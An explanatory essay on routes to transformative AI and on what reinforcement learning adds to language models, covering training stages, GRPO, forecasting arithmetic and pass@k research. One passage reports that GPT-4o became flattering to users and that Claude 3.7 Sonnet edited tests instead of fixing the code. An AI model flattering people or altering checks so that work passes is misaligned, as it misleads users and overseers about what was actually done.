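# Routes to transformative AI and what reinforcement learning means for when it arrives

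## Transformative AI and how models are trained today

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as it prepared to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave that rough definition and then a more detailed one, under which a system counts if it fits any of these descriptions:

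- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* was written only to stress how large a change the term implies and to distinguish it from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution". A change on the scale of the smartphone would be far too small to qualify.

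Forecasters often use two related terms interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Both terms describe abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry explicitly notes.

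Because of this difference, transformative AI could arrive before or after AGI. It would arrive first if a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments transformed the world while still failing at much that people find easy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives this possibility as the reason some scholars adopted the term "transformative AI". But AGI could also exist in a laboratory for some time before it changed much outside. Karnofsky's detailed definition makes the distinction a little less clear, since two of its descriptions concern what a system could do. He also grants that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

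Careful work also confuses AGI with transformative AI. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, is about AGI, but it puts roughly 40% on a "fast" scenario in which AI capable of transformative effects arrives within a few years. That 40% isn't directly comparable with AGI forecasts from elsewhere, because they are forecasts of a different event.

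### From raw text to a working model

Most current forecasts of transformative AI start from the language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It contains a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers change in stages during training. Leading companies publish little about their stages, so the clearest example is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code for every stage with *Olmo 3*.

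Models are first pretrained on text, which for Olmo 3 meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares this with the token that actually follows. The training signal is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over a lot of text. The loss is about 1.39 when $p$ is 1/4 and falls to about 0.69 when $p$ rises to 1/2. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as $e^{\text{loss}}$. In this example it falls from 4 to 2, as if the model had gone from guessing among four equally likely tokens to guessing between two.

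Pretraining produces a base model. It has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it was trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of text. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took around $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about twenty times as much.

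The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million prompts with full responses, most of which other language models had generated. Training still minimises the prediction loss, but on text that shows the desired behaviour, so the model learns to answer questions in the intended form. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting the base model's existing ability more than adding to it.

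Imitating a stronger model can stop helping, though. Ettinger and colleagues took a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, a model that scored well above it. Its average over a set of benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired each of those same responses with a worse one from a tiny model and trained their model to prefer the better of the two, the average rose to 72.9. This result comes from one model family, and the explanation offered, that the model had already seen better examples, is a conjecture. Still, it gives a concrete reason for wanting a training signal other than examples to imitate.

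Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies such a signal. In RL a system acts, receives a score, and is changed so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The input for Olmo 3's reasoning model was about 105,000 prompts, each with some way of scoring a response. The model generates the responses itself. *Controllable AI* writes the aim as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

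which means: find the parameters $\theta$ that make the reward $R$ as high as possible, on average, over outputs $x$ that the model itself produces. In the earlier stages the text to be matched came from somewhere else. What comes out is a model whose habits have shifted towards whatever the scoring favours.

In practice, these stages can repeat. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of training famous in early 2025, was trained with fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, and then RL again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the frontier pipeline a loop for this reason.

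The stages from fine-tuning onwards look small when measured by volume of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in these stages for the smaller Olmo 3 model, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion in pretraining, with another 150 billion tokens of more specialised text in between. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion against 8 trillion, with a further 3.2 trillion in between. These counts are a poor guide to how much compute RL uses, because a model can generate a great deal of text from a prompt of a few lines. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

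Training time is a better guide to RL's share of training. Of the 56 days it took to train the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47 went to pretraining and its follow-up stages. The team later continued the RL run for another 21 days on fewer chips, and stopped because it lacked computing power, although scores were still rising. 80,000 Hours reports that RL now takes most of the training compute at the leading companies.

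### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40. The model generates eight complete attempts, called rollouts. Three end in 40. The other five are wrong, perhaps because they subtract the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 without adding back the 10 numbers that are both. A short program compares each final answer with 40 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

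The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. In the method used for Olmo 3, the program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.625 for a right attempt and −0.375 for a wrong one. The training step then makes the tokens of the right attempts slightly more probable and those of the wrong attempts slightly less probable. Next time the model may get four out of eight. No one has shown it a correct derivation. An attempt that reached 40 by luck is reinforced as much as one with sound reasoning.

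If all eight attempts had been right, or all eight wrong, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have had nothing to learn from. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Before training the smaller model, they also ran eight attempts at each problem and dropped any that it solved more than 62.5% of the time, meaning six or more out of eight, so the problem above would stay in.

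RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. According to 80,000 Hours, training models to reason did not seem to work before 2023 because each step was so unreliable that long solutions almost never reached a right answer, which left nothing to reinforce. Developers can choose the number of attempts, or rollouts, per question. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a range from a few to hundreds.

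The reward in this example is a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute reliably. Mathematics with known answers, formal proofs and code with tests all allow it. The older alternative bases the reward on human preference. People compare a model's outputs and pick the more useful ones, and developers usually train a second model to predict those choices so that it can score far more outputs than people could read. This works for tasks with no single right answer, but the signal is noisier. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose verifiable rewards because a program could check the answers to all their prompts. That let them avoid a learned scorer "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal" (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

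With either kind of reward, a model can learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for flattering users, which Patel and AJ attribute partly to RL on users' preferences. They also describe Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing tests instead of fixing the code that was supposed to pass them. A "verifiable" reward comes from a reliable check, but that check may not measure what the developer cares about.

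A middle ground is to have another language model grade the response, sometimes against a reference answer or a written list of criteria. About a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's RL stage were general conversation scored this way.

### How a trained model uses its time, and how to score it

RL on problems with checkable answers has mostly produced models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and gives a justification for it. A model with one lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, reasons that being ground and drowned fits coffee best, and answers correctly.

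Those extra steps require computation each time someone uses the model, called inference compute to distinguish it from the compute used in training. Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model uses about $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP on a 100-token reply and a hundred times that on a 10,000-token chain of thought. 80,000 Hours equates 10,000 tokens with about an hour of human thinking, and puts OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, at around that level. Since then, OpenAI's models have generated more than 100 billion tokens on the way to a solution of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

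A developer can also spend inference compute on repeated attempts. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a model tries each of four problems eight times and succeeds 8, 3, 1 and 0 times. Its pass@8 is 75%, because it solves three of the four problems at least once. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averages 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. Training could raise pass@1 a great deal by making occasional successes regular, yet leave pass@8 unchanged. A central dispute about what RL teaches is whether it does more than this.

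A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model completes half of the tasks that take an experienced engineer two hours, its time horizon is two hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes. The evaluation organisation METR built the best-known version of this measure, mostly from software and AI research tasks. Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models in September 2026 had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability but managed only about three hours at 80%.

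### Why the route matters to a date

A route is a way of building AI that might lead to transformative AI, described by its training methods and the pieces it still lacks. To estimate an arrival date from a route, a forecaster has to identify what present systems lack, what would supply it, and how fast that supply grows.

Suppose the answer to the first two questions is a thousand times more training compute. 80,000 Hours expects the compute available for training to at least triple each year until 2028, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 6.3 years. It also estimates from past progress that better algorithms make each unit of compute go three times further every year. With both trends, the wait is 3.1 years. If limits on chip manufacturing hold compute growth to 50% a year, which 80,000 Hours thinks is possible from about 2029, and algorithms don't improve, the wait is 17 years.

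A forecast has to start with the route to transformative AI, because the route determines which quantity to extrapolate. If the missing piece is skill that RL can train, that quantity is RL compute, which could grow much faster than total training compute for a while. A company that moves RL from 1% of its training compute to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase with no new chips, but it can do this only once. Once RL has the larger share, further growth has to come from a larger total. More compute may not help if the missing piece is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience gained while a system is in use. The date would then depend on when someone finds a method that works, which can't be extrapolated from a growth curve.

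## The candidate routes and what each needs from reinforcement learning

Researchers have proposed six main routes to transformative AI. The table orders them by how much RL would have to achieve, from almost nothing to teaching a system nearly everything it knows.

| Route | What RL must achieve | Missing piece | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining with light tuning:** a larger language model, a little fine-tuning and supporting software | Almost nothing beyond getting the model to follow instructions | Enough text and compute for better prediction to bring reliable reasoning | Pretraining loss keeps falling, but lightly tuned models still lose their way on long jobs |
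| **RL on checkable tasks:** a language model plus large-scale training on verifiable rewards | Skill at tasks that take people hours and that a program can score | Carry-over to work that no program can score | Results in mathematics and code keep improving while other work stays flat |
| **Automated AI research:** models good enough to find whatever is still missing | Skill at long tasks with vague success criteria, such as choosing a research direction | Research judgement | AI does most of the labour of AI research and progress doesn't speed up |
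| **Continual learning:** a language model that keeps improving in use | Lasting gains from a few experiences, without loss of old skills | A reliable method of updating a model in use | Models that never change after training handle months-long jobs with notes alone |
| **Learning from experience:** agents that learn chiefly by acting, with or without a learned model of the world | Learning from scratch with little prior data | Much faster learning outside games and simulators | Such agents keep needing vast numbers of attempts at simple real tasks |
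| **Brain-based systems:** copies of a brain, or designs modelled on one | Learning from scratch for a design; nothing for a faithful copy | The brain's learning methods, or a detailed enough scan | Networks built on known brain mechanisms learn no faster than ordinary ones |

A harder route could arrive before an easier one. Pretraining with light tuning could be slow if it needs more text than exists, and continual learning could come quickly if someone finds a good method next year. The routes in the table differ in how much human writing helps the system. RL needs occasional successes to reinforce, and pretraining on human text supplies them, whereas an agent that starts without that text has to find its first ones by chance.

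Brain-based systems are hard to place in the ordering, because a faithful copy of a trained brain would already have that brain's skills. The version closest to ordinary AI research is a design modelled on the brain. The independent writer Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that DeepMind was taking this approach and meant to reproduce a mammalian brain module by module. Gwern guessed that the work would take another decade or two.

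Advocates of automated AI research, unlike those of most other routes, also don't have to know what is missing, because they expect the models to find it. By October 2025, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave some weight to this possibility in the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*.

### The case for pretraining with light tuning

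What Gwern calls the pretraining thesis holds that a model that predicts human writing well enough must somehow capture the logic, cause and effect, history and human motives that fill it. Gwern illustrates this in bits per character, which is pretraining loss with base-2 logarithms, so each halving of the probability given to the right character adds one bit.

Guessing at random among 256 possible characters gives a prediction error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers the error to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits on the same task, and Gwern estimated that the models of 2020 were more than 0.4 bits worse than that. On this view, nearly everything people would call understanding lies in that gap.

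Even a small drop in average loss could reflect a large gain in ability, because a single mistake adds little to the average. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" and gives each an equal chance incurs one bit of loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Forgetting ten sentences later that a character has died adds far less to the average.

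If reasoning contributes so little to the average, a model might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts, without ever learning to reason. Gwern listed this among the reasons for doubt, along with the possibility that the world doesn't contain enough text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, changed Gwern's mind because it learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so.

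For a forecast, the trouble is converting loss into ability. The curve that OpenAI's researchers fitted at the time was

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP) and $L$ is loss per token on the natural-log scale. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives 1.24, a fall of 28%. Gwern asked what a model would learn on the way down and answered, "I don't know."

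The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argues that even if perfect prediction would amount to general intelligence, that describes only the limit, and a forecaster needs to know when a model will get close enough. Enthusiasts expected the next affordable increase in scale to help because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. GPT-4 was later another such improvement, but two or three improvements don't show where the threshold for transformative AI lies.

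*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), makes a more theoretical version of the argument. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists have shown that most of its ability could in principle come from its predictor. A huge pretrained model with planning software around it therefore looks like a rough, practical approximation of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the view that pretraining and fine-tuning can take AI quite far, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Gwern had also mentioned AIXI, but as an example of a method that solves AI on paper and is useless in practice, and it remains hard to say which lesson applies.

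The proposal never relied on prediction alone. In 2023 Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper made a more practical case in *Scale, schlep, and systems*, a post on their blog Planned Obsolescence. "Schlep" is their word for the unglamorous work of turning a model into a useful system: better prompts, fact-checking steps, web search, tools for running code, and fine-tuning on small specialised datasets. They also include RL from human ratings, which is used to get the model to answer questions with knowledge it already has.

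Cotra and Piper expected each of the two ingredients to make the other more effective. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning helps only if the model is large enough, and helps larger models more. They also thought major economic change would probably come within a decade even if nobody trained a model bigger than GPT-4. But their example of an agent, Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted a language model to work towards a goal, kept generating reasons to do more research instead of the task. They expected better prompting, fine-tuning and scale to fix much of this.

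Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, expected the progress of base models to slow somewhere near the level of the best humans, because they improve by getting better at emulating human output. Cotton-Barratt compared the models of 2023 to a large workforce of experts who are slightly drunk and working from home, at about $0.60 an hour. Expert advice and much of management seemed feasible to automate. Research and the ability to form and carry out plans seemed harder, but automating them would change the most. Cotton-Barratt guessed that nearly full automation of both would take 5 to 15 years.

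The proposed way past the human level was scaffolding, which is software that prompts a model, processes its answers and selects the next prompt. This lets the model think for longer. Developers could then train the next model on the improved answers and repeat the process, at a cost that Cotton-Barratt put very loosely at $100 million to $100 billion a round. The approach depends crucially on answers continuing to improve with more thinking, more or less without limit. Humanity as a whole probably meets that condition, but Cotton-Barratt thought the models of 2023 probably didn't.

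Even if progress slowed near human level, this route could still lead to transformative AI, because cheap, fast human-level work in enough occupations would meet Karnofsky's definition. Reliability is the bigger worry. If a model completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time and can't detect its own errors, it will finish a 10-step job correctly about 90% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Scaffolding can add checks, but a model checking its own work may miss the same errors.

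Cotton-Barratt also preferred scaffolding for safety reasons. A scaffolded system writes its goals and plans in language that people can read, whereas training a model heavily to succeed at a task can leave them hidden in its parameters.

### Why laboratories turned to RL in 2024

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that from 2020 to 2023 companies mainly scaled up pretraining and added a tiny amount of other training. In 2024, he writes, reinforcement learning (RL) on chains of thought became a new thing to scale. OpenAI published few details of its reasoning model o1, but Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, writes that OpenAI apparently used RL to train a base model to give correct answers to hard problems in code, science and mathematics.

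One common explanation is that pretraining had stopped producing gains. In November 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scale, said results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relayed similar accounts from OpenAI employees about Orion, the company's next large model. Orion was better at language tasks, but some researchers there thought it might not beat its predecessor at coding. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported Sutskever's explanation at a conference that December, that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

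This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. It consists of the judgement of one eminent researcher, Sutskever, and some anonymous impressions of one model, all from late 2024. Sutskever had also just founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* reports that he wanted it to scale differently from OpenAI. None of this shows what pretraining could do with later methods and chips.

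Amodei's explanation for the turn to RL is that it offered cheaper gains, which could be true even if pretraining was working as well as ever. To illustrate how pretraining scales, he imagines a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. The next 20 points would cost another $900 million. Companies were spending so little on RL that an extra $0.9 million, from $0.1 million to $1 million, brought huge gains on mathematics, competitive programming and similar tasks. The pretraining figures are made up to show the shape of the curve, and the RL gains were confined to tasks with measurable results, but a laboratory facing anything like this thousandfold difference in price would still have turned to RL.

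The turn to RL is therefore weak evidence on whether pretraining with light tuning had failed. But it does make that route harder to test, because when developers put their best base models straight into heavy RL, outsiders rarely see what one could do with modern scaffolding and only a little tuning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2024 that the company would focus on o1 and its successors, The Decoder reported.

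Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach, which already includes RL, long chains of thought and tools, won't reach human-level AGI. The consensus is therefore also evidence that RL on checkable tasks won't reach it without additions. The missing capabilities they list include continual learning, much longer working memory and robust decisions in interactive settings. However, the consensus is about AGI, and transformative AI might need less.

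Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) linked this to growing confidence in the industry's technical path. His forecast is compatible with the view that current models lack some ingredients if those ingredients are extensions of current models, which is how Genewein and colleagues classify most of them. Sutskever seems to expect a bigger break from current models. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that another age of research would begin in 2026.

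### Why the routes aren't independent

A single system can belong to several routes at once. For example, a coding agent could be built on a large base model and trained with RL to write programs that pass their tests. A company could then use thousands of copies for AI research, and they could discover a good method for continual learning. If the resulting system transformed the economy, it could fit four rows of the table. A forecaster who estimated each row separately and added the results would count the same outcome four times. It is safer to ask which missing piece would arrive last.

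The routes also share inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together produce about a tenfold gain each year, with spending contributing a factor of 2.5. If spending stopped growing, the yearly gain would fall to about fourfold, and nearly every route would slow down.

Shared inputs can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six routes a 20% chance of producing transformative AI by 2035. If they were independent, all six would fail with probability $0.8^6$, or 26%, leaving a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose that all six depend on compute continuing to grow quickly, which has an even chance of happening. If it does, each route independently has a 40% chance, and if it doesn't, none succeeds. Each route still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is now

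$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^6) \approx 48\%$$

and if the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 20%.

A setback on one route could also help another. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to pursue new paradigms harder if scaling reaches a limit, so a stall in RL on checkable tasks might speed up progress on learning from experience. This effect is probably weaker than that of the routes' shared need for chips and money, at least over a few years, because a new paradigm has to be found and then scaled up.

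The existence of many routes does give some reason to expect transformative AI sooner. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* makes this argument with seven scenarios in which it arrives by 2035. Five of them come from a decision tree:

- In "Straight Path", scaling up compute is enough by itself.
- In "Rising Tide", scaling stalls, but feedback from the wider economy, such as AI revenue that pays for more chips, gets it moving again.
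- In "New Spark", scaling stalls and AI systems doing AI research keep progress at its old pace.
- In "New Engine", they make it faster than before.
- In "Dual Engine", scaling never stalls and AI-run research speeds progress up as well.

The other two scenarios depend on a new approach to building AI.

Because the tree is meant to separate the possibilities, a forecaster can add the probabilities of its branches without counting the same future twice. But a longer list of scenarios is better evidence only if each new one covers futures that the others left out. Someone who gives AI-run research a 30% chance of rescuing stalled progress in time might split that into 18% for "New Spark" and 12% for "New Engine", which leaves the total unchanged. The tree is also too coarse for questions about RL, because "Straight Path" covers both pretraining with light tuning and large-scale RL, and the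 two have very different requirements.

### Google DeepMind's classification

Genewein and colleagues instead start from the arrival of human-level AGI, whenever that happens, and describe four pathways from there to superintelligence. By superintelligence they roughly mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. The pathways are more scaling, a shift to a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on all four in parallel, with gains on one boosting the others.

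Three of these have rough counterparts among the six routes. Scaling covers pretraining and RL on checkable tasks, and AI that improves AI corresponds to automated research. A new paradigm could mean training agents with RL from the beginning or using brain-like hardware. Continual learning is a borderline case, since Genewein and colleagues treat it as an evolution of current models that AGI will probably already include. Groups of cooperating agents have no separate row in the table, because any of the six routes could supply the agents.

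Scaling looks much more promising from the later starting point than it does today. If one system can do any researcher's job, a million fast copies of it might well amount to superintelligence without another breakthrough. Before then, a million copies of a model that can't judge which experiments are worth running may all get stuck at the same point.

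## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

How much RL can contribute to any of these routes depends on whether it adds new abilities to a model already trained on a vast amount of text, or only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It follows the same steps as the earlier example of eight attempts at one problem: generate a group of $G$ attempts, give each a reward $r_i$, compare the rewards, and update the model. The direction and strength of the update for each attempt depend on its advantage, $A_i$:

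$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With three right attempts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} = 0.484$. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484, or −0.77. Olmo 3's version of the method subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives more weight to rare results. If only one attempt in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65.

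Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too much at once. For each token, the algorithm calculates the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the model generated the attempt. With a typical limit of 0.2, the algorithm stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct attempt once that ratio reaches 1.2. A small penalty also helps keep the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

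GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it can't identify which step led to the right answer. But it does compare successes with failures, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) explains why that matters. Suppose a bad habit appears in one of the three right attempts and four of the five wrong ones. The net push on it is roughly 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or −1.8, so the habit becomes rarer. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, would reinforce the habit because it trains the model to imitate the right attempts and doesn't use the wrong ones.

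### DeepSeek's demonstration

The best-known public demonstration is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO to the company's base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the response followed a set format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

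On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward wasn't based on either. It also mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and its responses were hard to read, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning stages to produce R1.

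A right-or-wrong signal was enough to make R1-Zero much more accurate than its base model. It is less clear where the gain came from, because the base model was already right 15.6% of the time and might solve many more problems with more tries.

### The case that RL only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models in mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on code and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the models without RL caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

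Their results for one 7-billion-parameter model, on competition problems held out from training, show the pattern developing:

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two measures can move in opposite directions because pass@256 gives nearly full credit for rare successes. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If RL makes the model more reliable on many other problems but lowers its success rate on this one to 1 in 10,000, pass@1 rises overall while the chance of solving this problem in 256 attempts falls to 2.5%.

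With so many attempts, the base model might have guessed some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The pattern was the same for code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass every test. On AIME, one RL-trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

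The base model assigned the RL-trained model's solutions to two AIME problems about the same probability as the likelier of its own responses. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. A model could therefore learn new reasoning from a stronger model's solutions, but RL didn't seem to be producing it.

In their explanation, Yue and colleagues contrast language models with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch. A language model has far more possible responses than a game has moves, and nearly all of those responses are nonsense. Pretraining makes RL possible by steering the model towards sensible responses, but it also keeps the model close to what it already knows.

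The difficulty is greatest on the hardest problems, because a group of attempts without a single success gives the model nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will get a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability and fine-tuning it on teacher-written solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. A few outside solutions can therefore help a lot, though the gain can't be credited to RL alone.

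### The case that RL builds new skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k comparisons are misleading on tasks where the base model already does well. This objection is fair for some of Yue and colleagues' results. Their base model reached 96.2% on the MATH500 benchmark with 256 attempts, so RL had almost no room to improve it. The objection is less convincing for the problems in the table, nearly a third of which remained unsolved.

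Yuan and colleagues built a task from invented functions that transform text strings. They first taught a model each function separately, such as $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, and then used RL on combinations such as $g(f(x))$. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including ones with more functions than any in its RL training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced none of these results.

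The results depended heavily on the choice of training problems. In the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues found that RL on the separate functions made the model excellent at each one but unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. RL on individual skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but it rarely helped with problems that needed two skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

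*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to the first was needed for the second, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, against 40.3% after ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, against 58.5%. The results show that training on pairs carries over to longer chains in models much larger than most toy experiments use. Because these are average scores, they don't show that the base model couldn't have solved the longer chains.

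RL can also change how a model combines skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied models on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models could handle more numbers and arrange the operations in patterns absent from training. However, they learned balanced arrangements before lopsided ones, and some lopsided ones stayed fragile.

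To test directly whether RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do, researchers need problems that the base model can't solve even in a great many attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study, as evidence that prolonged RL can make such problems solvable. Their own experiment uses an artificial language whose rules they know completely, so they could check every step. In pretraining, a model learned to replace strings of letters with single letters, one rule at a time. In RL, it had to reduce a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems.

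On the two hardest sets, of 16 problems each, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many more of them were invalid, and its progress levelled off.

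Still, every valid shortcut was made from rules the model already knew. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show in *Select and Improve* that RL can fail to find a useful method the model has not already seen. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers, showing it how to work forwards from the starting value, backwards from the result, or both. A model that had seen both methods learned during RL which one suited each problem, and scored at least 95% on problems longer than those in its fine-tuning data. Models that had seen only one stalled at about 50% to 60% and never found the other, even though it would have earned more reward.

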